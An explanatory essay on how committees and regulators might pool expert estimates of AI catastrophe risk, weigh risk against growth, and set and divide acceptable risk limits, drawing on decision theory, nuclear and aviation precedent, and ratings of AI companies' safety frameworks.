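In September 2026, the CNN journalist Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the chance of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had just put it at more than 10% within a decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Amodei would not give his own figure. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he said a single number makes the danger sound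 like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. He thought the risk was very low on the right path and perhaps higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one.

A single risk estimate is not enough for a government that can choose the pace of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the panel's medians, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and thinks each pace equally likely. Her overall estimate is 6%. The government can't use this figure to decide, because the risk would be 2% or 10% depending on its choice, and the 6% includes her guess about what it will choose.

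But the objection is a reason to give an estimate for each available choice, and Amodei gave none for either path. Even the panel's two figures only partly meet this need, because they assume slow or rapid progress for whatever reason. A government that forced the pace down might get a different result, for instance if other countries did not follow.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of disaster from an AI project at 1%, another puts it at 50%, and the law forbids anything above 10%. The simple average is 25.5%, so the project is over the limit.

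Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, which gives 1/99 for the first adviser and 1 for the second. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(1/99) or about 0.1005. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.1005/1.1005, or 9.1%, which puts the project within the limit even though the advisers' estimates have not changed.

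There is a reasonable argument for each method. If the committee believes that one of the advisers is right but has no idea which, the laws of probability give the simple average of 1% and 50%, which is 25.5%.

The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence better than the simple average, because the result doesn't depend on whether a committee combines its advisers' estimates before or after the evidence arrives. Suppose a test gives an alarming result that is ten times as likely if the project is heading for disaster as if it is safe. Each adviser should multiply their odds of disaster by ten, which raises their estimates to 9.2% and 90.9%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 50%, and so does multiplying the old geometric mean by ten. The simple average gives 50% if the advisers update first, but 77% if the committee averages their estimates first and then updates.

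The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If LeCun's figure is exactly 0.01%, pooling it with Yampolskiy's 99.9% gives 24%. If by "under 0.01%" he means one in a million, the pooled figure falls to 3%. No experiment could show which of the two he means, and the simple average is about 50% in both cases. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero however many others disagree, and in 2023 at least one researcher in twenty answered zero.

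How the committee divides up the possibilities can also change the geometric result. Suppose the first adviser's 1% consists of 0.9% for an accident and 0.1% for deliberate misuse, and the second adviser's 50% consists of 5% and 45%. If the committee pools accident, misuse and safety separately and then scales the results to add up to 100%, the chance of disaster is 5.7% instead of 9.1%. Simple averages always add up to 100% without scaling, and give 25.5% either way.

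The rule used to combine estimates affects the published figures. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning individual answers into one curve takes several judgement calls, even for the less emotive question of when AI will reach various milestones. According to a forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, some published aggregates of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten. A committee should choose its rule before seeing the estimates, because a chairman who had seen them could pick the rule that gave the answer he wanted.

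### Weights, shared sources and interested experts

A committee does not have to weight its advisers equally. If it gave the superforecasters and the AI specialists from the 2022 tournament equal weight, the average of their medians would be about 7%. To get below 5%, it would have to give the superforecasters at least 71% of the weight.

It is hard to say whose estimates deserve more weight. The superforecasters built their record on questions that were resolved within a few years. The specialists know the technology better, but some entered the field because they feared the technology. In other dangerous industries, analysts sometimes use a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which tests experts on related questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. Questions about human extinction have no known answers, so the test would have to cover something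 else, such as the speed of AI progress. An expert could do well on that test and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI systems.

The committee also needs to know where its advisers got their information. Suppose two inspectors both start by thinking there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. Each then runs a separate test and, based on the result, raises their estimate to 10%. Any average of their estimates is 10%. But if the tests are independent, each result multiplied the odds by 11, so together they multiply the odds by 121, and the combined estimate should be 55%. If both inspectors had read the same test report, 10% would be correct. Averaging is appropriate when advisers have weighed roughly the same evidence differently, but it can badly understate the danger when they have different evidence.

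Kauk's paper gives an extreme example of estimates that share sources. He put the question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. Kauk himself doubts that the answers are independent judgements, and a committee that treated them as 241 separate opinions would probably be too confident. Human experts who read the same few books and attend the same conferences have a milder version of this problem.

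Many experts have a stake in the answer too. In a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. An employee might play down the danger to protect the business, or exaggerate it because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. The organisers found interviewees through their own contacts, and safety researchers were over-represented, so these estimates are weak evidence of what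 AI staff in general believe.

A combined estimate can depend more on who is asked than on which average is used. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023, but the audience's median before the event was about ten times the researchers' 5%.

The AI Impacts survey reached a much broader group, but only about a tenth of the 19,874 people it invited replied. Half of the field puts the risk at 10% or more if those who didn't reply think like those who did, but only about 4% does if none of them put it that high. Neither extreme is likely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 round, revealed little about the questions in advance so that worried researchers would not be the only ones to take part. Portfolio notes that the latest survey probably under-represents frontier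 developers, whose staff now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants.

A committee could treat insiders mainly as witnesses. It should hear their evidence and reasons, because they know things about unreleased models that nobody else does. It could then take its estimates from people who have seen the same evidence but have no financial or reputational stake in the result, and report the insiders' own figures alongside.

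### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if the committee agrees on the probabilities, its members may still disagree about how much risk to accept. The economist Charles Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) shows how widely reasonable people can differ. In the model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year but carries a yearly risk *δ* of human extinction. Society can use the AI for *T* years and then switch it off, which ends both the growth and the risk.

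After *T* years, the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−*δT*), and consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*). If *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*, society should choose *T* to maximise

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth exceeds the loss from the added risk. The two are equal when

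*u*(*c*)/[*c* *u*′(*c*)] = *g*/*δ*,

where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 at present, from the extra pay that Americans demand for dangerous jobs and similar evidence. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right-hand side is 10. Society should therefore use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year.

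How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses the function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

where *ū* is a constant that sets the value of being alive and a higher *γ* means more curvature. (When *γ* is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*.) The results are:

| Curvature *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
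|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Everyone in this table agrees about growth, the yearly risk and the present value of life. They disagree only about *γ*, which determines how much a rich person gains from becoming richer, and this difference alone moves the acceptable risk from 2.4% to 33%. Economists commonly use values throughout the table's range of *γ*.

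With *γ* at 2 or 3, there is also a limit to how good wealth alone can make life. Suppose people could either keep today's level of consumption or take a single gamble between unlimited consumption and extinction. On the same figures, someone with a *γ* of 2 would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, and someone with a *γ* of 3 at most one in thirteen. For someone with a *γ* of 1, enough money could justify almost any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that people with a high *γ* would accept considerably more risk if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years do not lose value the way extra income does.

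The risk estimate still matters. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* would be 5, below the present 6, and nobody in the table would use the AI at all.

The model treats humanity as one consumer who receives all the benefits and bears all the risk. It also takes a price for life based on small, voluntary risks and applies it to the death of everyone. Its simple form leaves out people not yet born. The percentages are therefore no guide to policy, but the model suggests one reason people like Ada and Bram disagree.

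### Whose gains and losses count as equal

Ada's limit was 2% because she rated a disaster as 49 times as bad as success would be good. Bram rated it as 999 times as bad, so his limit was 0.1%. A theorem proved by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 shows what form a compromise between them must take. Suppose each member of a group judges options by expected utility, the group does the same, and they all use the same probabilities. If the group also prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, and is indifferent whenever they all are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

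The theorem does not supply the weights, so the committee has to decide how to compare Ada's gains and losses with Bram's. If a success would be equally good for both, the average disaster is 524 times as bad as a success, and the group's limit is 1/525, or 0.19%. If a disaster would be equally bad for both, Ada must gain about twenty times as much as Bram from a success, and the limit is 1.06%. The second assumption seems natural when the disaster is death, because each has one life to lose. But it also counts Ada's enthusiasm for the benefits about twenty times as much as Bram's.

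### Why a group cannot simply average both

Harsanyi's result depends on shared probabilities, which the experts lack. The natural extension is to pool the probabilities by one rule, pool the utilities by another, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that every such procedure must either let one member dictate or sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers, provided it can handle any mixture of opinions and adopts a probability when everyone already agrees on it.

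Cleverer ways of pooling beliefs and values mostly fail too, as the economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995. He assumed only that the group behaves like a consistent individual, with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. Outside special cases, such as when all members share the same values, the group cannot always respect its members' unanimous preferences unless it copies the beliefs and values of one member. Under a stronger unanimity condition, even copying one member does not work.

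The trouble arises because an expected loss is a probability times a loss, and the product of two averages usually differs from the average of the products. The group could instead average the expected values that its members each calculate from their own estimates, which always respects unanimity. But the group would then have no single estimate of the risk, so it could not tell a regulator whether a project exceeded a 10% limit.

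Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a solution in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), suggesting that a group should not always respect unanimity. Two men may agree to fight a duel because each is sure he will win, but at least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement gives others little reason to endorse the duel. They therefore require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members also agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. With this weaker condition and some technical assumptions, the group can be consistent, and its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probability a weighted average of theirs.

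This supports the simple average (25.5%) over the geometric mean (9.1%), at least for a group that accepts these conditions. It does not fix the simple average's problem with the order of evidence, or determine how much weight each person's probabilities and values should get. The two sets of weights can differ, so a committee could give specialists most of the weight on probabilities and give every citizen equal weight on values.

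### Spurious unanimity

Imagine that Erin and Faisal must decide on an AI project, and that both count its success as a gain of 1. Erin thinks the chance of disaster is only 1% but that a disaster would be a loss of 90. Faisal thinks the chance is 30% but would count the disaster as a loss of only 2, perhaps because he expects society to recover. Their expected values are:

- Erin: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 90 = +0.09
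- Faisal: 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = +0.10

Erin and Faisal both approve the project. But their average probability of disaster is 15.5% and their average loss is 46, which gives an expected value of 0.845 × 1 − 0.155 × 46, or about −6.3. By these averages, the group should reject a project that both members want. Philosophers and economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the two people's reasons contradict each other. Erin approves because she thinks a disaster is unlikely and Faisal because he thinks one would be bearable, but each rejects the other's reason.

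The −6.3 is the average of four calculations that pair each person's probability with each person's loss. Erin's own pairing gives +0.09 and Faisal's gives +0.10. Her probability with his loss gives +0.97, and his probability with her loss gives −26.3. The last pairing, which neither of them believes, makes the average negative. A defender of their agreement can say that the group is rejecting the project because of an opinion nobody holds.

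Still, the fourth pairing is possible. Faisal might be right about the probability and Erin about the loss, and neither has shown otherwise. The group would also reject the project under very different weights. If it keeps the average loss of 46, it would have to give Erin's probability at least 96% of the weight to approve the project.

The result depends on using simple averages. If the group took the geometric mean of both the odds and the losses, it would get a 6.2% chance of a loss of about 13.4 and narrowly approve, with a value of +0.11. This works because the example has only one possible gain and one possible loss. By Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, no such pair of averaging rules can respect unanimity across every set of options a group might face.

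Whether to override Erin and Faisal depends partly on who would suffer. If the disaster would hurt only the two of them, we could let them go ahead for their different reasons, as we let two people bet on a horse race. If it would hurt millions of others, their agreement is only weak justification for going ahead. Those people could reasonably point out that the project has approval only because one of the two ignores the other's estimate of the danger, while the other ignores the first's view of the harm.

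People can work at the same AI lab for incompatible reasons. Nanda, who thinks extinction is alarmingly likely, told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. A colleague who considered extinction a fantasy might stay because the work is interesting. An outsider who concluded from their presence that both find the risk acceptable would be wrong about at least one of them.

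### Rules for deep uncertainty

The calculations so far assume that everyone can name a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, said in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

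*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should not rely on these probabilities. There are no similar past events to count and no established theory from which to derive a probability, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more scientific. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, says that stating probabilities helps to identify the main uncertainties and lets others check who predicts well. This argument works well for forecasts of next year's AI capabilities but is much weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would survive to check the ones that were too optimistic.

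Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about how fragile the numbers are. But a government that ignores them must still allow or forbid the project, and it can use a rule that needs only a range of estimates. Take the two advisers who put the risk at 1% and 50%, and suppose success is worth 1 and disaster costs 9. The developer could also build slowly, which would halve the gain and cut the risk to 0.2% on the first adviser's view and 6% on the second's. The expected values are:

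| Option | If the first adviser is right | If the second adviser is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +0.90 | −4.00 | −1.55 |
| Build slowly | +0.48 | −0.07 | +0.21 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case rule looks at the lowest figure in each row and picks the option whose lowest figure is best. Here it forbids the project altogether, giving up a possible 0.48 to avoid a possible loss of 0.07. A rule called minimax regret asks how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Building now could cost 4, not building could cost 0.90, and building slowly could cost 0.42 at most, so this rule favours building slowly. The simple average agrees with it in this case. (A stricter worst-case rule ignores probabilities entirely and looks only at the worst thing that could happen. It would forbid both ways of building, however small the risk.)

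Under the worst-case rule, the most pessimistic adviser's estimate determines the decision. If the committee included Yampolskiy's 99.9%, nobody else's estimate of the danger of building would matter. The committee would need a standard for which estimates to include, such as whether other specialists find the reasoning behind them credible. That standard would largely determine whose estimates influence the decision, as weights do in an average.

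The worst-case rule is also less cautious than it looks, because its result depends on the value assigned to not building. That value is 0 in the table, but Bostrom would object that people die of diseases that AI might cure. If the value is −0.1 instead, the rule's result changes to building slowly.

The precautionary principle, which governments have mostly applied to the environment, has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weaker version would justify quite a lot of AI regulation without forbidding anything outright. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its developer has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger versions forbid everything, including precautions, because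 precautions carry risks too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defends a limited version of the principle. He would decide by the worst case only if nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Advanced AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the person. A healthy person with a comfortable income who would only get richer may care little about the gains, but someone with a fatal illness would not, which is one more reason to ask the people affected before choosing the rule.

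### What a committee should write down

A committee that publishes only its verdict hides most of these choices. It should record separately:

- the exact harm it considered, with a deadline;
- an estimate for each available option, including delay and doing nothing;
- each adviser's own range, reasons, main sources and financial interests;
- how bad the harm would be compared with the benefits, according to the people exposed to it;
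- the rules and weights it used to combine these, and whether other reasonable ones would have reversed the decision.

If Erin and Faisal had only voted, the record would show only two votes in favour. From the full record, anyone could work out that Erin would accept a chance of disaster of up to about 1.1%, and Faisal up to 33%. If a new test put the chance at 10%, only Faisal would still support the project.

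## Setting an acceptable level and dividing it among developers

Erin and Faisal would accept very different chances of disaster, but a regulator has to hold everyone to the same limit. Nuclear and aviation regulators chose their limits decades ago, and some are as low as one in a billion. AI has no such official limit, so each developer largely decides what is acceptable. A limit on each decision would not be enough, because twenty decisions that each stay within it can together carry twenty times the risk it allows.

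### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Before 1975, American regulators had no way to calculate how likely a reactor was to have a serious accident. They made cautious assumptions and required several layers of protection, but never directly answered how safe was safe enough, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two inquiries urged the Commission to state its aims more clearly.

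The Commission's advisers on reactor safety proposed trial limits in 1980, and treated the choice of numbers as mainly a social and political task. They compared nuclear power with coal. By their estimate, pollution from a coal plant that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill between 10 and 200 people. For a nuclear plant with the same output, they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed deaths from cancer and a goal of fewer than two. They also wanted large accidents to count for more than the same number of separate deaths, so they raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths. (By the same formula, human extinction would count nearly 100 times as heavily as eight billion separate deaths.)

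In 1986 the Commission adopted two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the first objective limits the risk to 1 in 2 million per year. The Commission's 1983 trial policy had also limited the chance of a large core melt to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, but the final policy left this out.

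Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a risk in the middle band is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means operators have to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that, for nuclear plants, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, who choose the job and get paid for it, HSE puts the upper limit at 1 in 1,000.

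HSE first published these bands for nuclear power and later extended them to other industries. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports over 150 responses to its proposals, most of them favourable. The limits still vary between industries because people accept some hazards more readily than others, according to the nuclear guidance on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

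In American aviation, the chance of any one fault that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators reached this figure by dividing up a larger one. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that about a hundred faults could each bring down an aircraft, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

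An AI regulator could not simply copy an acceptable risk level from another industry, because these levels differ too much. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

### What made the limits workable

Engineers can estimate very small risks because they have data on how often parts fail. If an aircraft has two independent control systems that each fail about once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. Engineers can calculate this without observing a billion hours of flight. An AI model does not have parts with known failure rates, so a regulator would have to rely on the record of whole models. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per release was below 5 in a million would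 take about 600,000 releases without a disaster.

Even with failure data, the estimates can be poor. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and operator. One was originally estimated to be about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident. After some recalculation, the estimate fell to twice as likely. If estimates for two similar plants can change this much, an estimate for a new kind of AI model could be wrong by far more.

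Nuclear regulators do not rely on the calculated risk alone. According to NRC, its 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced the rules that followed. British inspectors have numerical targets for accidents, but these are not legal limits either. ONR says they derive from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy. An American operator is bound by its licence, which covers such things as working equipment, operating procedures and regular tests, as NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains. The regulator uses the risk figure to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and operators must meet those rules before they can run a reactor. American AI developers do not need a licence, so a regulator could not use a risk figure for AI to judge licence conditions in the same way.

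If a country has 100 nuclear reactors and each one just meets the 1983 limit, the chance of a large core melt somewhere is about 1% a year. This is tolerable partly because most of the danger is local, so a new reactor hardly changes the risk for people who live near an old one. But a catastrophe caused by AI could reach everyone, wherever the developer was, so each new source of risk would add to the danger everyone faces.

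### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold for AI would state how likely a particular harm may be. For example, a regulator could say that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold instead describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that can do it. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. (The EU's AI Act also has a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which Koessler and colleagues consider useful only for picking out models that need a closer look.)

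Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly concern the harm that society wants to avoid. A capability may turn out to be harmless, or dangerous only if criminals can get hold of the model. A regulator can also apply the same risk threshold to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds may allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. If a company sets its risk threshold in advance, it can't raise the acceptable level after seeing an estimate. Developers also remain free to find cheaper or better ways of meeting the threshold.

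The main argument for capability thresholds is that people can test for capabilities. Risk estimates depend on facts no developer knows, such as how many terrorist groups want a biological weapon and how well the authorities watch them. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the final estimate. But small biases multiply across the steps, so if a biological attack takes five steps and each assessor's estimate is half the true probability, the final estimate is 32 times too low.

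A risk threshold can be used to set capability thresholds. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a successful biological attack, and two groups a year would try to use it for one. Without safeguards, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 20,000, because the risk from the two groups adds up. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the limit for each group rises to about 1 in 200. A model above the first capability threshold needs the safeguards, and one above the second is too dangerous to release even with them. If the number of groups doubled, both capability thresholds would have to halve, even if the model stayed the same.

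Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds could play a larger part if risk estimates became more reliable. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

Their advice assumes that tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. That was fair in 2024, but it looks weaker after Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds and with tests that had become too easy for Mythos Preview. Capability thresholds lose their main advantage if a regulator can't tell whether a model has crossed them.

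### Who sets the level for AI now

The EU comes closest to an official rule. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must write a safety framework, define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if they conclude that the risks are acceptable. However, the Code does not set a maximum probability or death toll, so each company first chooses its own level, and officials can then question its reasoning.

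Companies say little about what level of risk they have chosen. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first published in December 2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores for consistency. The table shows the results for five of the companies.

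| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

The scores for stating a risk tolerance were even lower. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Some companies describe the harm they want to avoid. OpenAI describes it as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse of its models, xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But none of the twelve states the probability it would accept for a given severity of harm, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would proceed at a 1% chance of thousands of deaths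 or stop at one in a million.

Every company except Google DeepMind scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

The exact scores deserve some caution. The researchers graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its documents suggest. They took their criteria from a risk management framework that SaferAI's staff had helped write, so a low score partly means that a company organises its work differently than that framework assumes. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. None of this affects the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

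The law may encourage developers to keep their risk limits vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company that states a precise limit takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. An official limit that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage.

### A risk budget for twenty decisions

A risk budget is a total amount of risk that society permits and divides among the activities that create it. Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. Five developers each make four major decisions a year, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If the regulator divides the limit equally among these twenty decisions, each may carry a risk of at most 5 in a million.

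Now suppose the regulator applies the limit of 1 in 10,000 to each decision separately. The chance that all twenty turn out safely is 0.9999²⁰, which leaves a yearly risk of about 0.2%, or twenty times the limit, even though every developer has obeyed the rule.

The ceiling is an example, but it would be high by nuclear standards. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from AI would equal the most Britain tolerates for a member of the public near a nuclear plant, and would be about 200 times the American objective for prompt deaths. The expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. Even so, developers may have to change course to stay below the ceiling. The expert panel's median forecasts for a disaster that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 equal about 0.03% a year with slow progress and 0.14% with rapid progress, or roughly three and fourteen times the ceiling.

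The budget of 5 in a million depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens to the total if one of them fails while the developers still follow the rule.

| What goes wrong | Yearly risk | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | Equal |
| Ten developers make four decisions each | 0.02% | 2 times |
| Each pair of models adds a further 1 in a million | 0.029% | 3 times |
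| Each release stays equally dangerous for five years | 0.05% by the fifth year | 5 times |
| Every risk estimate is ten times too low | 0.1% | 10 times |

The simplest problem is that the number of developers can change. If new companies join, the regulator has to give each developer a smaller share or exceed the total. A company could also split one large release into several smaller ones and claim a share for each, unless the regulator allocates the risk budget by developer instead of by release.

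Another assumption is that the risks simply add up. They may not if models are more dangerous together. For instance, one model might find a flaw in a bank's software and another might write the code to exploit it. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even a tiny risk from each pair matters. A release can also make other decisions riskier by pushing rivals to hurry. Neither effect appears in an assessment of a single model.

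A yearly budget also leaves out any risk that a decision creates after the year ends. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit companies' business cycles but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Open weights make this problem worse because people can keep using them long after the developer has moved to its next model. The regulator could count the risk over a release's whole expected lifetime against the developer's budget, so open releases would use up much more of it than closed ones.

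A budget based on adding up the separate risks keeps the total below the ceiling whether or not the twenty decisions are independent. If they are independent, the total risk is almost exactly the sum of the separate risks. If they tend to fail together, perhaps because all the developers rely on the same safety technique, the total is smaller than the sum and the budget is stricter than necessary. In the extreme case, where either all twenty cause a disaster or none do, the yearly risk is only 5 in a million.

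Mistakes that developers share in their estimates are more dangerous than independent ones. If each developer used a different method, some would probably overestimate the risk and others would underestimate it. If they all used the same flawed test, every estimate could be ten times too low, and the total risk would be ten times the ceiling. The regulator could hold back part of the risk budget as a margin, but covering a tenfold error would take 90% of it.

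### Marginal risk

Developers often judge a decision by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to the danger others already create. Anthropic's objection to the Fable 5 order partly relied on this reasoning. If other models could write the same exploit, taking Fable 5 offline deprived its users of a useful product without making anyone safer. Koessler and colleagues also think marginal risk is usually the right measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, since a developer is not responsible for all the world's cybercrime.

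Several companies' frameworks allow them to judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it lists. In 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework so that it could consider how much risk a release adds compared with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, as did the older Anthropic policy that SaferAI graded.

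But marginal risks can add up to much less than the total risk. Suppose five developers offer similar models, and criminals need only one to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The chance of such an attack is 1% a year as long as any of the models is available. If one developer withdraws its model, the criminals use another and the risk stays at 1%. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing all five models would eliminate the 1% risk.

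Limiting only the marginal risk of each release also lets the total risk grow over time. If a rule allows each release to add up to 1 in 10,000 to the existing yearly risk, the first release could raise that risk from zero to 0.01%, and a second developer's release could raise it to 0.02%. With twenty such releases a year that all stay available, the yearly risk would reach about 1% after five years without any release breaking the rule. A developer could also stay within the rule by splitting a larger step into several smaller releases.

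The result depends heavily on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether to compare a new model with a world without AI, with competitors' current models or with the developer's own earlier ones. Including models that rivals are expected to release is worse still, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If the baseline is whatever the least careful developer has done, other developers gradually adopt that company's standards.

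Companies have a serious argument against fixed limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Customers might then move to the more dangerous products, and the total risk could rise. In its older policy, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards to match a rival's, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

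This defence works for a company that has no power over its rivals, but a regulator has that power and can limit the total risk. It could also keep the useful part of marginal reasoning by fixing the baseline at a particular date. Every developer would then measure the risk it adds from the same starting point, and one company's release would not raise the baseline for the next. If five similar models together created a 1% risk, the regulator would divide that risk among their developers, so none could claim to have added no risk.

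### Ways to share the budget

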